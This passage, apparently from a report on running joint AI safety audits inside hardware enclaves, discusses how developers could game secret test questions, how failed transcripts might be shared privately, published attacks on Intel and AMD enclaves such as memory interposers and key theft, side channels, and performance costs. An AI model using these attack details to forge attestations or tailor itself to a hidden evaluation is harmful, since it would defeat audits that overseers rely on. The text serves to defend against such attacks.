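Petrie and colleagues point out that secret questions stop a developer from training a model to behave safely only on the tested tasks, or to hide its abilities on them. But a developer that gets many scores can adapt to a test without reading it. Trask and colleagues cite a study of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, in which one developer tested 27 private variants and published the best result. If chance moves each score by about three points, the best of 27 equally safe models will look about six points safer than it is. In a joint test, the developer could choose that model for release, and the attestation of its inflated score would still be valid.

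A developer could make small changes to its model, ask for a new score after each one and keep those that happen to suit these 200 questions, rather than improve its answers on debt in general, as the auditor wants. The auditor could make this harder by giving only a pass or fail while the model was still changing, and by using new questions for the published score. A public log could record every attempt, so that readers would know how many came before each result. Scores broken down by subject are more useful for repairs but reveal more about the questions.

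The developer could also learn about the test from volunteers' individual results. It could enrol an invented user whose notes were all about gambling, then one whose notes were all about medication, and see which set affected the score. To limit this, the auditor could report individual results only in broad bands and keep part of the test for volunteers it had recruited directly.

### Who may read a failed answer?

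Suppose 22 of the auditor's prompts produce a harmful answer only when the model has the woman's memory. The developer would need to see what went wrong to correct it, and the auditor would want to check that the grading program had judged the answers correctly. But each transcript contains a secret question and may contain something about her illness or debts.

In the Gemini trial, Google received AVERI's findings but no transcripts. That was a reasonable compromise for a test without personal data, but a qualitative finding such as "the model is too ready to help with medicines" helps an engineer much less than the transcript of the failed conversation would.

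The auditor could give the developer some transcripts and retire the questions in them. But if each round disclosed the 11% of remaining questions that failed in this way, only about 31% of the original set would still be secret after ten rounds. An auditor with a large reserve of questions can accept this loss, but one with a small set of carefully written questions about self-harm could not, and would have to decide which failures justified disclosing a question.

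Retiring a question does not protect the user's privacy. It would be better to reproduce the failure without her notes. Before the test, the auditor would write profiles of, say, 50 invented people with different jobs, illnesses and money problems. When a prompt failed with a real user's memory, the program would try it with each profile and look for one that produced the same kind of failure. The developer would then get a transcript in which every personal detail was invented.

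The choice of profile could still give her away. If the program tested only her memory and returned a transcript about an invented man with depression, the developer could guess why. The program should therefore combine the failures from many volunteers' tests and release a profile only when a noisy count showed that similar failures had occurred for enough volunteers. The count would use part of the privacy budget, like any other result.

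Under this rule, common failures would reach the developer and rare ones would stay in the enclave. A rare failure might be the most dangerous. For example, an assistant might encourage one user to harm herself because of an unusual combination of notes. The program could warn her privately and offer to show her the conversation or send it to a clinician she had chosen in advance. Only she could decide whether the developer should see it. The auditor would have to agree beforehand to give up the question.

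## Which attacks have broken enclaves, and who could mount them?

Rules about what may leave an enclave offer no protection if the host can read the enclave's memory or fake the enclave. Since late 2024, university researchers have broken all the main server enclaves that Intel and AMD sell. Some attached a home-made device to the server's memory, while others only had to control the server's software.

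ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency, sorts attackers by their access: other customers on the same machine, administrators of the host, people with physical access to the server, and the chip maker and its suppliers. Whoever hosts a joint test has both administrator and physical access, so the choice of host determines whose secrets these attacks would threaten.

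### Why encrypted memory still leaks

TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt everything that the processor sends to the memory chips, but the encryption is deterministic. The result depends only on the key, the data and the place where the data goes:

C = E(K, a, P)

Here P is a 16-byte block of data, a is its physical address, K is the key and C is the encrypted block. If a program writes the same block to the same address twice, the same C appears both times. Someone watching the memory cannot read the block but can tell when it repeats.

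Suppose the grading program in the illustrative test writes each verdict to the same address, as 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and the rest of the block never changes. An observer who captured every write would see one encrypted value 312 times and another 88 times. Harmful answers are presumably rarer, so the observer could guess which value means harmful. An observer who also knew which runs included the woman's notes could count 52 harmful answers with the notes and 36 without. Those counts give the exact effect of her notes, however much noise the program adds before it releases a result.

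The remedy is to mix in a number n that changes with every write:

C = E(K, a, n, P)

Identical data would then look different each time. If the processor also checked that a block coming back carried the latest n, nobody could replace it with an old copy. Intel once sold this kind of protection in the PC version of SGX, its older technology for isolating a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel dropped it on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The woman's notes would fit easily in 512 MB, but a large model on its way to the GPU would need far more.

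Intel has since discontinued the PC version, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* concludes that, as of 2026, waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic.

### Attacks on the memory modules

The cheapest attack, BadRAM, exploits the chip on each memory module that reports the module's size to the processor. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) made this chip report too large a size, so that two addresses referred to the same memory location. The host could then use the second address to reach memory that the processor was protecting at the first. The attack broke SEV-SNP's attestation and required about $10 of equipment and one-time physical access to the module.

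The Record's *BadRAM* lists hostile cloud company employees and law enforcement officers among those who could tamper with a memory module. An intruder might even change the module's chip remotely if the manufacturer has not locked it. AMD's processors gave attackers more options than Intel's, as heise online's *BadRAM* explains. AMD has added a check for duplicate addresses, which TDX and the server version of SGX also have.

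The same team then built an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its socket. Their attack, Battering RAM, gets past the check because the interposer behaves normally at first. Later it redirects addresses, which lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents, according to The Hacker News (2025). KU Leuven, where several of the researchers work, says the device costs under 50 euros.

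A group at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used an interposer only to read memory traffic, not to alter it. Their first attack, WireTap, worked on the older DDR4 memory and extracted a server's attestation key within 45 minutes, as SecurityWeek reported. With TEE.fail they extended it to DDR5, the memory in current servers, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Their set-up cost less than $1,000, compared with the roughly $170,000 that earlier work had estimated.

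| Attack | Products affected | Equipment | What the researchers obtained | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Mainly SEV-SNP | About $10 | False SEV-SNP attestation | Firmware that checks for duplicate addresses |
| Battering RAM | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under $50 | Free reading and writing of SGX memory; corruption and replay on SEV-SNP | None from AMD; Intel recommends an integrity mode on newer processors |
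| WireTap | SGX with DDR4 | About $1,000 | Intel attestation key | None |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key; signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine | None |

The attack is a little harder than the price of the equipment suggests. The TEE.fail attack could observe only one of the sixteen memory channels that Intel requires for TDX, so it also required control of the host's operating system to steer the right data onto that channel. The company running the server already has that control, but an outsider who slipped into a data centre would struggle to get it.

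AMD treated BadRAM as a flaw, rated its severity medium and assigned it a CVE number (AMD, *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*). It has refused to fix the interposer attacks, saying that physical attacks are outside what SEV-SNP is meant to withstand (AMD, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025; AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

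Intel takes the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM and did not assign them catalogue numbers. As extra protection against duplicate addresses, it suggests an integrity mode available on its fifth-generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 models. This mode does not protect against an interposer that only observes memory traffic. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as affected and leaves the company's position unchanged. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change how these processors encrypt memory.

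### How a stolen key makes a false enclave look genuine

The most valuable thing in a server's memory may be the key that signs its attestation. To sign a message, the processor uses its private key d and a secret number k that it chooses afresh each time. In the common scheme ECDSA, part of the signature is

s = k⁻¹(z + rd) mod n

where z is a hash of the message, r is the other part of the signature and n is a public constant. Everyone can see r, s and z. Anyone who also learns k can rearrange the equation and calculate d.

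While signing, the software looks up values in a table in an order that depends on k. The table is encrypted in memory, but the encryption is deterministic, so Chuang and colleagues could recognise which entry the processor was reading. They recovered k from a single signature. Programmers often write signing code to take the same time whatever the key is, which protects against attackers who measure how long signing takes. This did not protect the AMD virtual machine that the team attacked, because they were observing the encrypted data as the processor read it.

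On Intel's processors, the stolen key belonged to a small Intel-signed enclave that certifies each server's attestation keys. With it, the researchers could certify their own keys and use them to sign any TDX or SGX report. Their server had Intel's best security status, "UpToDate", so even a developer who required the latest firmware would have accepted the forged reports.

A dishonest host could therefore start an ordinary virtual machine and write a report containing the agreed program's measurement, the developer's nonce and the host's own public key. The report would pass every check described earlier, so the developer's key service would release the weights' decryption key, and the host would read the weights.

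The GPU's report doesn't prevent this. Combining it with the processor's report helps only if the processor's report is true. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation without breaking into the GPU, by presenting a GPU report from another computer as their own. They were running two applications without any protection, one of them a front end for a language model. Both applications relied on dstack, software that *Cove* also uses, so an audit built from *Cove*'s components could accept the same forgery.

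The forger doesn't have to be the host. If the woman's phone accepts any genuine Intel processor, someone who has stolen a key from one server and can divert her connection can pose as the test enclave from anywhere. Keeping a list of acceptable processors would be tedious for a private AI cloud with thousands of servers, but a joint test may need only one server. The parties can therefore agree on its processors' certificates beforehand and refuse all others. A thief could then no longer pose as the enclave with a key from another machine, but the host of the approved machine could still do so with a key stolen from that machine.

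### Attacks through the host's software

Intel and AMD promise to protect a confidential virtual machine from the host's administrators. When researchers break that protection, the companies usually issue a fix, and a careful party can require it. Three recent attacks on SEV-SNP show how much this safeguard depends on a fix being available and the reported version number being accurate.

StackWarp exploits the part of AMD's processors that tracks the stack, where a running program stores the addresses it must return to. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* explains that the hypervisor could set an undocumented configuration bit that AMD had failed to protect. A processor core can run two threads at once, and by changing the bit from one thread, the hypervisor could shift the stack's position in a confidential virtual machine running on the other. The program inside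 would then continue from the wrong place or with the wrong data.

Although this doesn't decrypt anything directly, *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues) shows how to use it to take control of the virtual machine. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack could recover a 2,048-bit RSA key from one faulty signature, bypass password checks and run code in the virtual machine's kernel. A host that reached the kernel during a joint test could read the notes, the questions and the weights as they passed through.

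The flaw affects all five generations of AMD's Zen design, according to CISPA, the German research centre where the team works. AMD released microcode updates in July and October 2025. Running a test on a server with only one thread per core would also block this attack, which needs a second thread on the same core.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) attacked an earlier step, the setup of the table that SEV-SNP uses to record which virtual machine owns each 4 KB page of memory. The hardware checks this table before allowing any access. AMD's secure processor writes the first version when the server starts, but the motherboard's firmware sets some of the routes that data takes inside the chip. The host controls this firmware, and SEV-SNP's security is not supposed to depend on it. The researchers found that the firmware could misdirect the secure processor's writes, so the table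 was never initialized correctly.

The host could then read and change anything in the victim's memory. It could also forge attestation reports and run the virtual machine in debugging mode without the report showing it. The team told AMD in August 2025, and AMD acknowledged the flaw and planned to give it a catalogue number. The team also suggests two ways to prevent the attack. A valid SEV-SNP report from a hostile host provides little assurance until a party has confirmed that AMD has fixed the flaw on the exact processor it means to use.

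The third attack makes some version numbers meaningless. AMD derives the key that signs a report from a secret in the chip, the root seed, and from the version of the firmware. In simplified form, the value for version v comes from applying a hash function H to the root seed R again and again:

S(v) = H applied 255 − v times to R

Firmware at version 10 can calculate the value for version 9 by hashing once more, but not the value for version 11, because nobody can run a hash function backwards. So as long as R stays secret, an attacker who takes over old, flawed firmware should still be unable to sign a report that lists the firmware as new.

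In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted R on EPYC Milan, the first AMD generation with SEV-SNP, using only software. They first took over the secure processor through a flaw that AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021. They then found that AMD had blocked outsiders from reading the sensitive fuses (tiny switches that permanently store data in the chip) but had not properly blocked them from writing to the fuses. With R, they could forge reports for any firmware version.

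Demanding recent firmware does not protect a party that accepts Milan processors from this attack, because the host could have loaded an old version, copied R and falsely claimed to run current firmware ever since. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack on one Milan model and published their code. They make no claim about later generations. The simplest precaution is to refuse Milan processors for a joint test.

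The number of published breaks depends partly on how much outsiders can see, so these results don't establish that Intel's processors are safer. AMD has published more than Intel, which helps both attackers and defenders. Schlüter and colleagues also wanted to examine Intel's version of the routing check, but gave up because it is proprietary and undocumented. Intel has had to repair TDX too. Researchers have run TDX virtual machines one instruction at a time and watched for patterns, and ANSSI cites a case in which researchers used Intel's own defence against this to extract information.

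### What a host can learn without breaking in

A host that obeys every hardware restriction can still watch how the enclave uses the machine. Some of this leakage comes from encrypted memory. On older AMD processors, the hypervisor could read a confidential virtual machine's encrypted contents and compare them over time, without an interposer. In Heracles, another attack by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, the attacker gets a SEV-SNP system to encrypt data of the attacker's choice and looks for matches (a chosen-plaintext attack). AMD's Zen 5 processors can hide the encrypted contents from the hypervisor. Chuang and colleagues also bypassed this feature, but they needed physical access to the machine to use their interposer.

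Hosts can also see which pages of memory a program uses, because they manage the memory. Suppose the assistant's software searches the woman's notes for each of the auditor's questions and opens only the relevant ones. The host might see pages 12 and 47 open for one question and page 80 for the next. Only someone who knows what those pages hold can interpret the pattern. A developer that already has her notes on its own servers, and knows how its software arranges them, could work out that pages 12 and 47 describe her debts, and so learn the subject of the auditor's secret question.

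According to ANSSI, chip makers do not claim to prevent such observation, whether through page accesses, the processor's caches or its performance counters. The test program could prevent most of it by reading all the notes for every question and discarding what it doesn't need. Text is small enough for this to be practical, but the search software's developer would have to rewrite it.

The length of the answers is harder to hide, because the host sees a small transfer each time the GPU sends a token back through the bounce buffer. A refusal might take 40 tokens and a full answer to a dangerous question 600, so the host could count transfers to tell which prompts the model had failed. Whisper Leak, an attack Microsoft researchers published in 2025, similarly inferred the topic of a chatbot conversation from the size and timing of encrypted internet messages as the reply arrived.

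A joint test doesn't stream answers to anyone, so an eavesdropper on the network would have little to measure. The host is better placed to infer the answers' lengths. To hide them, the program could make the GPU generate 600 tokens for every answer and discard the surplus. If 88 of the 400 answers were long and 312 were short, this would mean generating 240,000 tokens instead of about 65,000. Running many prompts together would obscure the lengths with less computation, but perhaps not completely.

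A host with physical access could also eavesdrop on Hopper's unencrypted links between GPUs. Otherwise, Gu and colleagues' study of the H100 exposed no weights or prompts. NVIDIA's confidential mode therefore has a better public record than the processors it depends on, but it is newer and fewer outsiders have examined it.

### Whose secrets does the host reach?

The answer differs for each possible host.

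| Host | Secrets within its reach | Why it might want them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The auditor's questions and grading code, and the user's notes if it doesn't already have them | To prepare the model for the test |
| Auditor | The weights and the user's notes | To study or copy the model |
| Unrelated cloud company | All three | No direct use for them, but a bribed employee or a government might have one |

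In the Gemini trials, Google was both developer and host, so the auditors faced nearly all the risk of a physical attack and would have had no way to detect an interposer. Google's weights faced little of that risk, since a company gains nothing by attacking its own server to steal its own model.

If the auditor were the host, the developer would have the most to lose, because frontier weights are worth far more than the $1,000 of equipment. Even a developer that trusted the auditor completely would be right to worry, since a small nonprofit's server room is probably easier to burgle than a cloud company's data centre.

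The woman is exposed in every row of the table. She can't host a frontier model at home, and someone could misuse her notes without having all of them. TEE.fail and WireTap recovered keys, which are short and which programs use in predictable ways. Reconstructing eight months of notes from repeated encrypted blocks would be much harder. But a host with a stolen attestation key could request the notes from her phone and receive them in readable form, so the difficulty of decoding memory traffic gives her little protection.

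### The makers and ANSSI

Chip makers and ANSSI agree that the protection enclaves offer does not cover physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues observe that makers designed server enclaves for data centres whose operators provide physical security. Many customers, however, bought them because they did not want to trust the operator.

ANSSI advises customers not to rely on confidential computing if the cloud company might be hostile, advice that is missing from the marketing. It recommends that they switch to a company they trust or use their own dedicated hardware in a place with controlled access. It also considers the technology too weak to stop a hostile administrator who makes a targeted, active attack. On this point it disagrees with the makers, who claim that the technology stops administrators.

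ANSSI published this on 1 October 2025, before TEE.fail and the reports on FABRICKED and Milan. For AMD, the later evidence supports it. SEV-SNP was supposed to protect against an administrator who controls the host, but such an administrator could misroute the secure processor's writes or forge an attestation report for any firmware version.

The agency still recommends turning on confidential virtual machines wherever they are available, because they make it harder for other customers to spy on a workload and for an administrator to read memory directly. This protection is useful in a joint test because a dishonest host would have to install malicious firmware or open the server, and there is a fair chance that a colleague would notice.

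ANSSI's claim that users can never meaningfully attest a shared "confidential service" run by a cloud company is less convincing, because Apple's phones check the attestation of its private cloud before sending data. ANSSI has a more specific objection to rented virtual machines, which is that the cloud company usually supplies the firmware that starts the machine, and sometimes a virtual security chip, and customers can't inspect or replace all of it. ANSSI found no cloud offering that let a customer verify the whole startup of a confidential virtual machine. Customers with the expertise can already do this on a dedicated server.

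### Choosing and guarding the machine

None of the available precautions deals with all the attacks.

| Precaution | Helps against | Does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral host | One party attacking the others | The host's own staff, or a government that can compel it |
| Physical inspection | Interposers fitted to the test server | Someone who copied a key before the inspection |
| Proof of location or a list of accepted processors | False enclaves running elsewhere | The owner of the approved machine |
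| Minimum firmware version | BadRAM, StackWarp and other repaired flaws | Interposers, unpublished flaws and forged versions on Milan |

Moving the test to a neutral host is the most useful precaution because it separates physical access from the motive to misuse it. But it also gives one company access to everything, so the other precautions still matter.

Location proofs are better suited to open networks than to joint tests. Chuang and colleagues report that operators of blockchain services have turned to such proofs since TEE.fail, because anyone could join some of their networks with a machine at home. Rezabek and colleagues' *Proof of Cloud* would show the auditor that an enclave was in a named data centre. If the developer under test owns that data centre, the proof only confirms that the developer can open the server. Intel's suggestion that platform owners show which machines they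 control by identifying their certificates has the same limit. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse the machines it is responsible for. The parties could then hold that organisation to account, but they could not see what it does to the machines.

Every party should set minimum versions, which takes little effort, but these always lag behind the discovery of flaws. For part of 2025, AMD and the researchers knew about StackWarp while vulnerable servers still counted as fully updated. AMD had fixed the flaw on most processors before it became public in January 2026. A dishonest host that found a flaw first would have no reason to report it.

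Cloud customers rarely inspect servers and may not know which building a server is in, but inspecting a single test server would be practical. An inspector could remove the memory modules, check for interposers and altered size information, fit seals and leave a camera running. The timing of the inspection matters more than its thoroughness, because the WireTap attack took only 45 minutes, and an attacker who copies an attestation key can remove the interposer and use the key months later, when an inspector would find an ordinary server.

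The parties would therefore do better to start with processors that none of them has controlled. A neutral organisation could buy new ones, record their certificates, install them in a locked cage and let the developer and the auditor each post an observer. The key services and the woman's phone would accept only those certificates. After the test, the organisation could keep the server sealed for the next one or retire it. The organisation would only have to guard a room, and the arrangement would be close to ANSSI's advice to use dedicated hardware in a controlled place.

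Enclaves would still be exposed to unpublished flaws and to attacks by chip makers and their suppliers, whom everyone who uses an enclave has to trust. A developer might accept those risks for a model it already sells to millions of people, but not for an unreleased one.

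## What does it cost, and would another method cost less?

A test takes longer inside an enclave than on an ordinary server. Published measurements of the extra time range from about 1% to more than 100%, mostly because the researchers used different software and workloads.

### Fast arithmetic, slow crossings

NVIDIA's confidential mode barely affects how fast a GPU calculates. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that a B300 kept 99.8% of its speed when multiplying large matrices with the mode on. A chain of 96,000 multiplications took 7.03 seconds without the mode and 7.04 with it. The GPU works on unencrypted data, so the delays come from moving data or commands between the processor and the GPU, partly through the bounce buffer, or between GPUs.

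The processor directs the GPU by sending it commands, each of which starts a small program. Producing one token can take hundreds of them. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai measured 3.45 microseconds per command on a B200 with confidential mode off and 15.7 with it on. If a step needs N commands, the mode should therefore add about

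N × 12 microseconds

Verma and Drean found a similar slowdown on the B300. Most of the delay came from preparing to encrypt a command, not from encrypting it.

CUDA graphs avoid most of this overhead. The software records the series of commands once, and the processor then replays it with a single command per step. Asad and Grunseid tried both methods on an artificial workload with 181 commands per step.

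| How the processor sends the commands | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2,644 microseconds | 6,358 microseconds | 2.41 times |
| As one recorded graph | 2,500 microseconds | 2,589 microseconds | 1.04 times |

The formula predicts about 2,200 extra microseconds for 181 separate commands, but the measured difference was 3,700. Asad and Grunseid call 12 microseconds a minimum, and they measured 31 when eight GPUs shared one enclave.

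Real software rarely uses a single graph. vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models, splits the recording at every layer that relates tokens to one another, which leaves about 185 commands per step. In one test with eight requests at a time, confidential mode cut vLLM's output from 1,772 tokens a second to 1,179.

Another delay comes at the end of each step, when the processor copies the new token from the GPU. Normally this copy runs in the background while the processor prepares the next step. In confidential mode, it blocks the program that schedules the work, so the GPU sits idle. With a small model on one GPU, this reduced the speed of SGLang, another program for running models, by 34% to 39%. Asad and Grunseid then moved the copying to a separate thread, which cut the time per token from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, the same as without confidential mode.

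Researchers disagree about which crossings cause most of the slowdown. Yin and Wang traced a 26% loss of speed in vLLM almost entirely to 1,138 small copies, which took 1,389 microseconds each instead of 32, and they ruled out the launch commands. Asad and Grunseid attribute a similar loss to those commands. The two studies used different models and versions of vLLM, so both explanations could be right. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed by switching off a feature that tries to overlap copying with other work. An auditor's engineers could easily try both that setting and fuller graphs.

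### Why the published figures disagree

The "less than 5%" overhead figure in Trask and colleagues' paper on the Gemini trials comes from NVIDIA's 2023 blog post about the H100. Other early measurements on single Hopper GPUs were close. Phala's *Confidential Computing on Nvidia H100 GPU* (2024) put the overhead below 5% for most typical queries, and a later version of the same study, Zhu, Yin and colleagues' *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), put it under 7%. Phala sells enclave services, but the academic study *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found a similar loss on the H100, 4% to 8%, that shrank as batches and prompts grew.

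*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), by Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla-owned Anonym, is the most relevant check on the Gemini figure, and its results are less favourable. The tests used the same type of Google Cloud machine as the trials. When requests arrived faster than the machine could handle them, the same amount of work would have taken 17.7% longer in confidential mode for Mistral-7B and 21.1% longer for Qwen3-30B-A3B. (Wang and colleagues call these drops in throughput, but they divided by the slower speed. The actual drops were 15.0% and 17.5%.) They advise customers to reserve 15% to 25% extra capacity. Google's own model server may handle confidential mode better, but the 5% figure would need to be confirmed by measurement on that machine.

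The percentage also depends on the baseline. *OpenPcc* reports a median loss of 3.78% in the speed of writing answers on an H100, but its unprotected version also sent every request through a gateway that slowed it down. A delay common to both versions lowers the percentage difference between them. Schambach and colleagues measured overheads of 35% to 62.8% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on an H200, while Verma and Drean report 8% for a Llama model of the same size on the same GPU. Schambach and colleagues used short prompts, batches as small as one request and software from early 2025, which probably explains much of the gap.

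Measurements on the newer Blackwell GPUs come mainly from companies with an interest in the result. Tinfoil, where Verma and Drean work, and Phala, where Yin and Wang work, both sell enclave services. Confidential.ai is in the same field, and NVIDIA makes the GPUs. No university or customer seems to have published a comparable study yet.

| Work on Blackwell GPUs | Measured by | Effect of confidential mode |
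|---|---|---|
| One short request at a time, ordinary vLLM, eight GPUs | Verma and Drean | 118% longer between tokens |
| 32 requests with long prompts, same software and GPUs | Verma and Drean | 49% longer between tokens |
| Various models and loads, one GPU | Yin and Wang | 1.1% to 27.6% fewer tokens a second |
| Restoring a saved conversation from main memory | Yin and Wang | 131% longer to the first token |
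| Answers of 256 tokens, tuned SGLang, eight GPUs | Asad and Grunseid | 14.4% fewer tokens a second |
| Answers of 2,048 tokens, same software and GPUs | Asad and Grunseid | About 3% fewer tokens a second |
| Fourteen load settings, tuned SGLang | NVIDIA | 1.0% to 7.5% fewer tokens a second |

Much of the difference between the top and bottom rows comes from tuning. Verma and Drean measured the low end of their range, about 1%, with software that NVIDIA had adapted to confidential mode. Large batches and long prompts also reduce the percentage loss, because the GPU does more work between crossings and the fixed delay per step has less effect. In one of Verma and Drean's tests, the loss fell from 22% with 128-token prompts to 11% with 8,192-token prompts and longer answers. A memory test should therefore have a smaller loss, since the user's notes lengthen the prompt.

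Faster hardware loses a larger share of its speed, because the arithmetic speeds up and the crossings don't. Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300 with the same model. Splitting a model across more GPUs also adds crossings. On a model with 229 billion parameters, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 3% with eight GPUs and 1.5% with four. The four GPUs still delivered 94% of the eight-GPU speed. If the model fits on four GPUs, an auditor with eight could run two copies instead of one.

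Some of the best results are less impressive than they look. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but the average across its fourteen settings is 96%. Yin and Wang's 1.1% figure comes from a test that sent the server little more than one request a second, too few to show how much capacity it had lost. An early run by Asad and Grunseid overstated the loss, showing 16% instead of 2%, because previous work had left the GPU in a faulty state. They now restart the machine before each measurement. Most of the B300 figures from Phala and Tinfoil come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

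### Training and looking inside

Some auditors will want to fine-tune the model to see whether it has a hidden ability. Training slowed more than well-tuned question answering did. Verma and Drean measured throughput losses of 18% and 21% for training all the weights and about 30% and 32% for training an adapter. Training an adapter involves less arithmetic but much of the same coordination, so the crossings take up a larger share of the time. This matters for a service that wants to train each user's adapter inside an enclave, because a 32% loss of throughput makes the job take nearly 50% longer. Asad and Grunseid found losses of only 10% to 13% in eight-GPU training, but with different models and software.

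Reading a model's activations also adds overhead. McCann-Sayles and Verma report an overhead of 33% to 38% for GLM-5.1 with the hooks that Pour Demain used in its demonstration of glass-box access. However, their table lists 33.4% for GLM-5.1 and 38.3% for another model, which they don't name.

With hooks in use, vLLM has to send every command separately, because a recorded CUDA graph would skip the hooks' Python code. When McCann-Sayles and Verma ran the unnamed model that way without hooks, confidential mode still added 33.1%. The hooks therefore account for only a few percentage points.

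These percentages leave out a much larger slowdown. Without confidential mode, the unnamed model took 0.445 seconds with graphs and 1.567 seconds with the hooks attached. In confidential mode with hooks, it took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long as with graphs and no confidential mode. Most of that slowdown came from losing graphs, which would also happen outside an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping graphs for the layers without hooks, which would help in both cases.

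### The bill for a thousand users

Suppose 1,000 volunteers let an auditor test their assistants. The auditor sends 200 prompts with each person's memory and allows 500 tokens per answer:

1,000 × 200 × 500 = 100 million tokens

Assume that a server with eight GPUs generates 2,000 tokens a second and that each GPU costs $5 an hour. That speed is realistic for a large model, since Asad and Grunseid got about the same from their 229-billion-parameter model in confidential mode with answers of a similar length.

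| Condition | Extra time | Hours | Cost of the GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enclave | None | 13.9 | $556 |
| Enclave, small overhead | 5% | 14.6 | $583 |
| Enclave, large overhead | 38% | 19.2 | $767 |

The 5% figure is somewhat optimistic for answers this short. Asad and Grunseid's loss at 512 tokens was 10%, which would make the run about 15.5 hours. The 38% row doesn't include the slowdown from hooks outside the enclave. If the server generated 2,000 tokens a second without hooks, and the auditor attached them for the whole test, the run would take about 68 hours, based on the unnamed model's figures. It would make more sense to attach them only for a small sample of prompts.

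The example counts only answers written with memory. The answers without memory would start from the same empty notes for everyone, so the program could share them among all volunteers. It should still write several answers to each prompt, because otherwise one unusual answer would affect all 1,000 comparisons. Fifty answers to each of the 200 prompts would add 5 million tokens, or about 40 minutes.

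Reading the notes could add to the cost. If each person's notes ran to 20,000 tokens and the model reread them for every prompt, it would read four billion tokens, 40 times as many as it wrote. GPUs read text much faster than they write it, but rereading the notes would still be wasteful. The program should read each person's notes once, keep the intermediate results in the GPU's memory for all 200 prompts, and then delete them before loading the next person's notes. This also avoids moving the results to main memory and back, which more than doubled the wait for the first token in Yin and Wang's test.

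Loading the weights takes from minutes to an hour, depending on the software. Yin and Wang loaded a 59 GiB model into a confidential B300 in 287 seconds with vLLM's usual loader and in 8.4 seconds with one they had written. Both runs used confidential mode, so the mode does not explain the difference. At those rates, loading the 744 GB of GLM-5.1 would take about 56 minutes with the usual loader and under two minutes with theirs. Fetching the encrypted file from storage would take additional time.

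Attestation is quick by comparison. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.16 seconds for the processor and GPU together, with the verifier on the same machine and some checks left out. *OpenPcc* needed 2.03 seconds, or 3.3 for the first report. If each of the 1,000 phones requested its own report, the reports would take about 34 minutes. The processor could produce most of them while the GPUs worked on other people's prompts.

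On these assumptions, a well-tuned enclave adds about $30 to the computing bill and a poorly tuned one about $200. Judging by the 100 person-days NCC Group spent on Google's private cloud, reviewing the code would cost far more. Computing time would matter more if the auditor needed two dozen answers per prompt. The test would then take about 14 days without an enclave and 19 with the larger overhead, and either is too long for the last week before a release.

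A small model can run in an enclave without a GPU, which avoids slow transfers to and from the GPU and the need to trust NVIDIA. *Confidential LLM Inference* measured throughput losses below 10% for Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters on Intel CPUs, compared with the same CPUs without an enclave. But CPUs are slow at this work even without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues paid $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for their CPU-only audits, and at that rate 100 million tokens would cost $5,800.

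### Could mathematics replace the enclave?

Three cryptographic methods offer some of the same secrecy or assurance without relying on a chip maker's key. The attacks on attestation make them attractive, but each is still far too slow or otherwise unsuitable for testing a large model.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. Given E(a) and E(b), the encrypted forms of a and b, the computer can produce E(a + b) or E(a × b) without learning a, b or the result. The developer could keep its weights on its own servers and run them on encrypted notes and questions that neither it nor the cloud host could read. But every operation is much slower than normal, and the software has to approximate some of a language model's functions with additions and multiplications.

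*OpenPcc* reports that one such system, THOR, processes about 0.2 tokens a second on a GPU. That figure apparently comes from a test in which THOR took ten minutes to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a model of about 110 million parameters that reads text but doesn't write it. At that speed, the 100 million tokens in the example would take nearly 16 years on one GPU, and a frontier model would be far slower. With this method, the auditor also couldn't tell which weights the developer had used. Someone would eventually have to decrypt a result, so the user and the auditor would need to share control of the key, and the grading would have to run on encrypted answers.

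Secure multi-party computation divides each secret among several servers. For example, one server could hold 52 and another 55 to represent the number 7, if both count in a circle from 0 to 99. Neither share reveals the 7. To add two secret numbers, each server just adds its own shares. Multiplying a secret x by a secret w is harder:

(x₁ + x₂)(w₁ + w₂) = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₁w₂ + x₂w₁

Each of the last two products combines a share on one server with a share on the other, so the servers must exchange disguised messages to calculate it. A large model does billions of multiplications per token, and although the servers can group these multiplications, the traffic still slows the computation.

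The developer, the auditor and a consumer group could each run one server, which would suit a joint test. The secrets would stay safe as long as the three parties didn't collude, or in some designs as long as most of them were honest. But according to *OpenPcc*, SPRINT, a recent system of this type, requires the developer to fine-tune the model first. SPRINT also adds random noise to protect privacy. The auditor would then test altered weights, and the result might not hold for the model customers use.

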